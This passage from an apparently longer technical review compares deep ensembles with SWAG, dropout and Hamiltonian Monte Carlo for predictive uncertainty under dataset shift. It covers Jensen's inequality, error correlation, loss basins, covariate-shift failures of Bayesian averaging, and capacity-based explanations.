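The NLL of the averaged probabilities is never worse than the average NLL of the separate networks. This follows from the shape of $-\log p$, which is a convex curve: a straight line between any two points on it lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points. If M networks give the true label the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, then

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(-\log p_m\bigr)$$

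The two sides are equal only if all the networks give the same probability.

Suppose three networks give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, which average 1.03. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.69. Most of the gain comes from averaging the third network's confident mistake with the other predictions. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the average would still be 0.5, but the gain would be only 0.01.

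*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the gain in Brier score equals the variance of the networks' probabilities, summed over the classes. In a two-class version of the first example, the networks' scores average 0.713 and the averaged prediction scores 0.500, so the variance is 0.213.

This guarantee does not extend to accuracy or calibration. If three networks in a two-class task assign the true label probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them are right, but their average prediction of 0.40 is wrong. Its NLL (0.92) is still lower than the networks' mean NLL (1.17). Calibration can get worse too, because averaging calibrated networks produces underconfident predictions.

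A good set of networks needs members that perform well individually and disagree with one another. In Ashukha's experiments, a single SWAG sample was usually worse than an ordinary network. Jensen's inequality can't explain why ensembles beat SWAG, because it compares an average only with its own members and applies equally to SWAG's samples and dropout's passes.

### Why thirty similar networks can be worth less than five

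Suppose each network's prediction has a random error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two networks have correlation $\rho$. The error of the average of M predictions then has variance

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\bigl[M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2\bigr] = \sigma^2\Bigl(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\Bigr)$$

Adding networks shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. The table shows the share of the variance that remains for two hypothetical correlations.

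| Correlation between errors | 1 network | 5 networks | 30 networks | Unlimited networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging thirty samples with a correlation of 0.9 removes only about a tenth of the variance, while averaging five networks with a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half. Even two networks with a correlation of 0.3 would leave only 65% of the variance, whereas samples with a correlation of 0.9 leave at least 90%, however many are averaged.

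This pattern resembles the published results. SWAG gained little from doubling its samples from 50 to 100, and Ovadia's group got most of an ensemble's benefit from five members. But the formula applies to squared errors in numerical predictions from equally accurate networks, so it is only a rough guide to NLL. It also leaves out systematic errors, such as every network mistaking a blurred truck for a car, which averaging can't correct.

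### Disagreement within and between training runs

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how similar networks from one training run are. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and compared pairs of networks by the share of test images on which their predicted classes differed. Some networks came from separate random starts. They made others from a single run by applying dropout, moving the trained weights in random directions, or sampling from a Gaussian fitted to weights from the end of the run. One Gaussian had a separate variance for each weight, much like diagonal SWAG, and another had a low-rank covariance.

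Two networks can disagree because one is less accurate, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the sampled network's error rate and plotted the result against accuracy. They also calculated the expected disagreement for two extreme cases. If two networks each classify ten classes with 90% accuracy and make independent errors, they disagree on 19% of images. If the second network is instead a copy of the first with some answers changed at random, its accuracy has to fall to 73% before the two disagree that often.

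Real networks fell between these extremes. Networks sampled from a single training run lost more accuracy for each increase in disagreement, while separately trained networks disagreed a lot and stayed accurate. The difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

Fort and colleagues also tested five CIFAR-10 networks of each kind on photographs of house numbers. They measured the networks' disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the same as mutual information except that the published formula sums the networks' contributions instead of averaging them.

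| Source of the five networks | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Separate runs disagreed more than four times as much as samples from the low-rank Gaussian. They also disagreed the most on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, by a wider margin than on clean images. This is direct evidence for the usual explanation, because overconfidence is also worst under strong corruption.

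Neither Gaussian was quite the same as SWAG's, however, because SWAG combines the two kinds of covariance and collects its checkpoints at a constant, fairly high learning rate. In their similarity experiments, Fort and colleagues normally halved the rate every ten epochs, which probably made their Gaussians narrower than SWAG's. In the later benchmark by Mucsányi's group, SWAG's samples disagreed with each other nearly as much as an ensemble's members did on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. SWAG's samples are therefore probably less similar than the house-number results suggest, at least when its learning rate is well chosen.

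A 2026 test shows that having several members isn't enough if they are too alike. BatchEnsemble uses fewer computing resources than a deep ensemble because its members share most of their weights and differ only by a small adjustment to each layer. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports that it behaved more like a single network than an ensemble.

### Does the disagreement require separate basins?

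Fort and colleagues argue that ensemble members disagree because their separate random starts lead them to different basins of the loss. Wilson and Izmailov make the same argument about the Bayesian average. If predictions hardly change within a basin, a second sample from it mostly repeats the first, while a network from a new basin adds different predictions. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg also attribute the strongest uncertainty estimates to methods that cover several basins.

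Researchers usually say that two separately trained networks are in different basins because the loss rises and then falls along a straight line between them. But the networks are also connected by curved paths along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues followed one such path and found that the predictions changed considerably even though the accuracy barely did. Two "basins" may therefore be parts of one connected low-loss region, and networks in that region can make very different predictions.

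Better evidence for this comes from *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021), which reports the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run later used as the reference for judging SWAG. They ran three chains from different starting points on CIFAR-10. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities, pooling the chains added little variety to what a single chain produced. It would have added much more if each chain had been stuck in a basin with its own distinctive predictions. For the same amount of computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

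A single Monte Carlo chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated basins, so one connected region seems to contain most of the useful variety. SWAG may therefore do worse because it samples only a small patch of that region, not because it fails to leave it. The variety still isn't easy to reach, since the Monte Carlo run on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

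Attempts to match deep ensembles with less computation have had mixed results. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) found it hard to build an ensemble within one basin that performed as well as a deep ensemble. Fort and colleagues found that networks from a cyclical method, like those in Ashukha's comparison, were fairly diverse, but significantly less so than separately trained ones. Cyclical methods therefore seem to get only part of the way out of their original basin.

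However, two methods that need only one training run have beaten five-network ensembles. Daxberger's Gaussian did better on strongly corrupted images, and Quint's Perturb-and-Correct method did better at detecting unfamiliar ones. Separate runs reliably produce useful disagreement, but a single run can produce it too.

### Are ensembles better Bayesian averages?

Wilson and Izmailov argue that ensembles do well because they approximate the Bayesian average better than methods that sample from one basin. They tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 Monte Carlo chains to get close to the true average. The ensemble's predictions quickly approached that average as they added networks. Variational inference got hardly any closer with more samples, and it was extremely overconfident in the gaps between groups of training points.

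That experiment didn't include SWAG, and the result doesn't apply to it. On CIFAR-10, Seligmann and colleagues found that SWAG's probabilities were closer to the Monte Carlo reference than an ensemble's.

A larger difficulty is that the reference itself performs poorly under shift. Izmailov and colleagues compared it with cheaper methods on CIFAR-10, training them all on the same 40,960 images without data augmentation. The distances below are total variation from the reference on corrupted images. The first row compares one chain with the other two.

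| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Distance, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.334 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.214 |
| SGLD with momentum and learning-rate cycles | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.194 |

On clean images, the reference tied with the last method for the highest accuracy and beat a single network by more than six points. On corrupted images, it lost its entire lead over the single network and fell six points behind the ensemble. The method closest to the reference was also less accurate under corruption than either plain SGLD or the ensemble. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if being closer to the Bayesian average made a method robust.

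The reference was worse than the ensemble at classifying familiar objects when the images had changed, but it was better at recognising unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was slightly higher on CIFAR-100 (0.857 against 0.853) and clearly higher on house numbers (0.881 against 0.853).

### How a nearly exact average fails

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explain this weakness in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between inputs and labels the same. Their simplest example uses MNIST's handwritten digits, which always have black corners. Black pixels have the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to the corner pixels are always multiplied by zero, and the training data provide no information about those weights. Bayesian inference therefore leaves them at their prior distribution, so every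 sampled network has random values for them.

Random weights on the corner pixels do no harm as long as the corners stay black. If noise brightens them, each sampled network multiplies the noise by its own random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training avoids the problem through weight decay, which shrinks any weight that doesn't help fit the data. The corner weights end up near zero, so the noise has little effect.

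The same thing happens whenever some combination of inputs never changes in training. Suppose two inputs always add up to one. Adding any number t to both of their weights and subtracting it from the bias b gives

$$(w_1+t)x_1 + (w_2+t)x_2 + (b-t) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b + t\,(x_1+x_2-1)$$

The last term is zero on all the training data, so the data can't determine t, and each sampled network has a random value for it. If corruption raises the sum of the inputs to 1.4, the last term becomes 0.4t, a random disturbance. A single network trained with weight decay has a fixed t, the value that keeps its weights smallest.

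In convolutional networks, the relevant combinations are those within small patches of the image, because the first layer processes only one patch at a time. Noise should do the most damage, since it breaks the regular patterns in these patches, while rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian networks in the digit experiments were most competitive on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, and often did worse than a single ordinary network on noisy ones. One version did no better than guessing under fog and increased brightness, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

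Izmailov and colleagues also tested the explanation with a new prior that lets first-layer weights vary only a little in directions where the training data don't vary. This made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles under shift, though some corruptions remained a problem. The improvement is good evidence that Izmailov and colleagues had found the main cause.

Deep ensembles avoid this problem because they average ordinary trained networks. SWAG and dropout mostly avoid it too, because both are built on ordinary training. In SWAG, for example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, the data produce no gradient for its weights, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero without any random movement. Once they are close to zero, their values are nearly the same in every checkpoint, so SWAG's Gaussian has almost no width in that direction.

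This mechanism explains why ensembles and SWAG can both beat a more faithful Bayesian method under corruption, but not why ensembles usually beat SWAG. Avoiding the problem also depends on weight decay. Without it, the corner weights would keep their random starting values, which differ between an ensemble's members, so noise in the corners would affect each member differently.

### Would one larger network do as well?

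Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble has any advantage under shift beyond that of a better single network.

Among single networks, accuracy on a shifted test set closely follows accuracy on the original one. Suppose that networks with 95% accuracy on the original images typically reach 85% on the shifted ones. An ensemble that also has 95% on the original images is unusually robust only if it exceeds 85% on the shifted ones. Ensembles of four showed no such robustness when compared with 137 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. The lines relating shifted to original accuracy, fitted separately to ensembles and single networks, were almost identical. There was no visible difference in NLL or the Brier score either.

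The evidence is weaker for calibration. A single network's ECE on familiar data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend to compare the ensembles against. Abe and colleagues instead used a squared version of the calibration error, and by that measure the ensembles were no better under shift than single networks that were equally well calibrated on familiar data.

They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide. Both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. The ensemble and the wide network also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, and their gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. However, the wide network had roughly four times as many weights as the whole ensemble, because quadrupling the width gives most layers about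 16 times as many.

Its size helps reconcile the result with the 2019 control, in which merely doubling a network's width didn't help on badly corrupted images. The 2019 network also wasn't chosen to match the ensemble on clean images, and Abe's claim applies only to networks that do match.

Abe and colleagues also question whether disagreement between ensemble members is a special signal of shift. They split an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' disagreement and their average uncertainty, as the mutual information formula splits entropy.

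Uncertainty here is one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. If three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.287 is the members' average uncertainty and 0.213 is disagreement between them. As expected, disagreement was higher on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same. It rose under shift only because individual members were unsure about more images.

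That is a real objection to treating disagreement as a separate measure of unfamiliarity. But disagreement can still help calibration, because it lowers the ensemble's confidence, and does so more often on shifted images. Higher accuracy can't fully explain the ensembles' better calibration, since the deep ensemble in the 2026 BatchEnsemble study was less overconfident than an equally accurate dropout network.

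Abe and colleagues still consider ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and they acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always easy. Their finding describes what an ensemble's advantage consists of, but doesn't reduce that advantage over one SWAG run of the same architecture.

### Theory for and against the capacity explanation

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of Abe's result for a simplified network. Its hidden layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the last layer. If each network has more hidden units than there are training examples, it can fit the data perfectly. The average of infinitely many such networks is then identical to one infinitely wide network, and a finite ensemble is close to a single network with the same total number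 of units.

In this setting, disagreement measures how far a typical member is from the infinitely wide network. It therefore indicates how much the predictions would change with more capacity, rather than where training data are scarce. Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the study by Abe's group, so the theory isn't an independent check, although a proof needs independent confirmation less than an experiment does.

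*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) reaches a stronger conclusion for similar models. If the penalty on large weights is set to its best value, one model with all the hidden units always performs best, and splitting them among several models can at best come close.

Both theories leave out the separate basins that Fort and colleagues consider essential. They assume a fixed hidden layer, so fitting the last layer is a convex problem with only one basin. Real networks also learn their hidden layers, and two training runs may learn different features.

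Results from language models suggest that ensembles do more than add capacity. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained several language models on the same data with different random seeds and averaged their logits. Based on fitted curves, it predicts that the loss would reach a lower limit if one kept adding models of a fixed size than if one kept enlarging a single model.

These limits are extrapolations, and the experiment didn't test dataset shift, but it is the clearest recent evidence that size alone doesn't explain an ensemble's gains.

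### Members that share a pretrained model

If separate basins matter, ensembles should gain less when every member starts from the same pretrained network. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (2023) tested this with ensembles of up to five image classifiers. Members fine-tuned from one pretrained network stayed in the same basin, with no significant drop in accuracy along the straight lines between their weights. On every task tested, ensembles of these members were significantly worse than ensembles whose members came from separately pretrained networks.

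This supports Seligmann and colleagues' suspicion that ensembling DistilBERT helped so little on the WILDS text tasks because the members were in the same loss basin.

Shared pretraining can't explain the difference between images and text, because the image classifiers also shared a pretrained network, with only the last layers starting from different random weights, and ensembling still helped them a great deal. On photographs from new cameras, ensembling lowered confidence by eight points, so the members must have disagreed often. The length of training can't explain the difference either, because the camera task used 97,000 weight updates and one of the text tasks used 84,000.

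Training can move networks with identical initial weights into different basins. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) trained two copies of a network from the same initial weights on separate parts of a dataset, using the same random noise in training for both. Deep networks ended up in different basins, while networks with one hidden layer did not. The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same data, so this setup doesn't quite match theirs.

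The learning rate may be part of the answer. Fort and colleagues found that the order of the training examples made networks differ more when the learning rate was higher, and language models usually need a low rate in fine-tuning to keep what they learned in pretraining. That could make text models more similar to each other than image models are, but Seligmann and colleagues didn't test it. Before training a full ensemble, anyone fine-tuning a model can train two members and count how often they disagree on unlabelled data from the new setting. If they almost never disagree, adding more members trained in the same way is unlikely to help.
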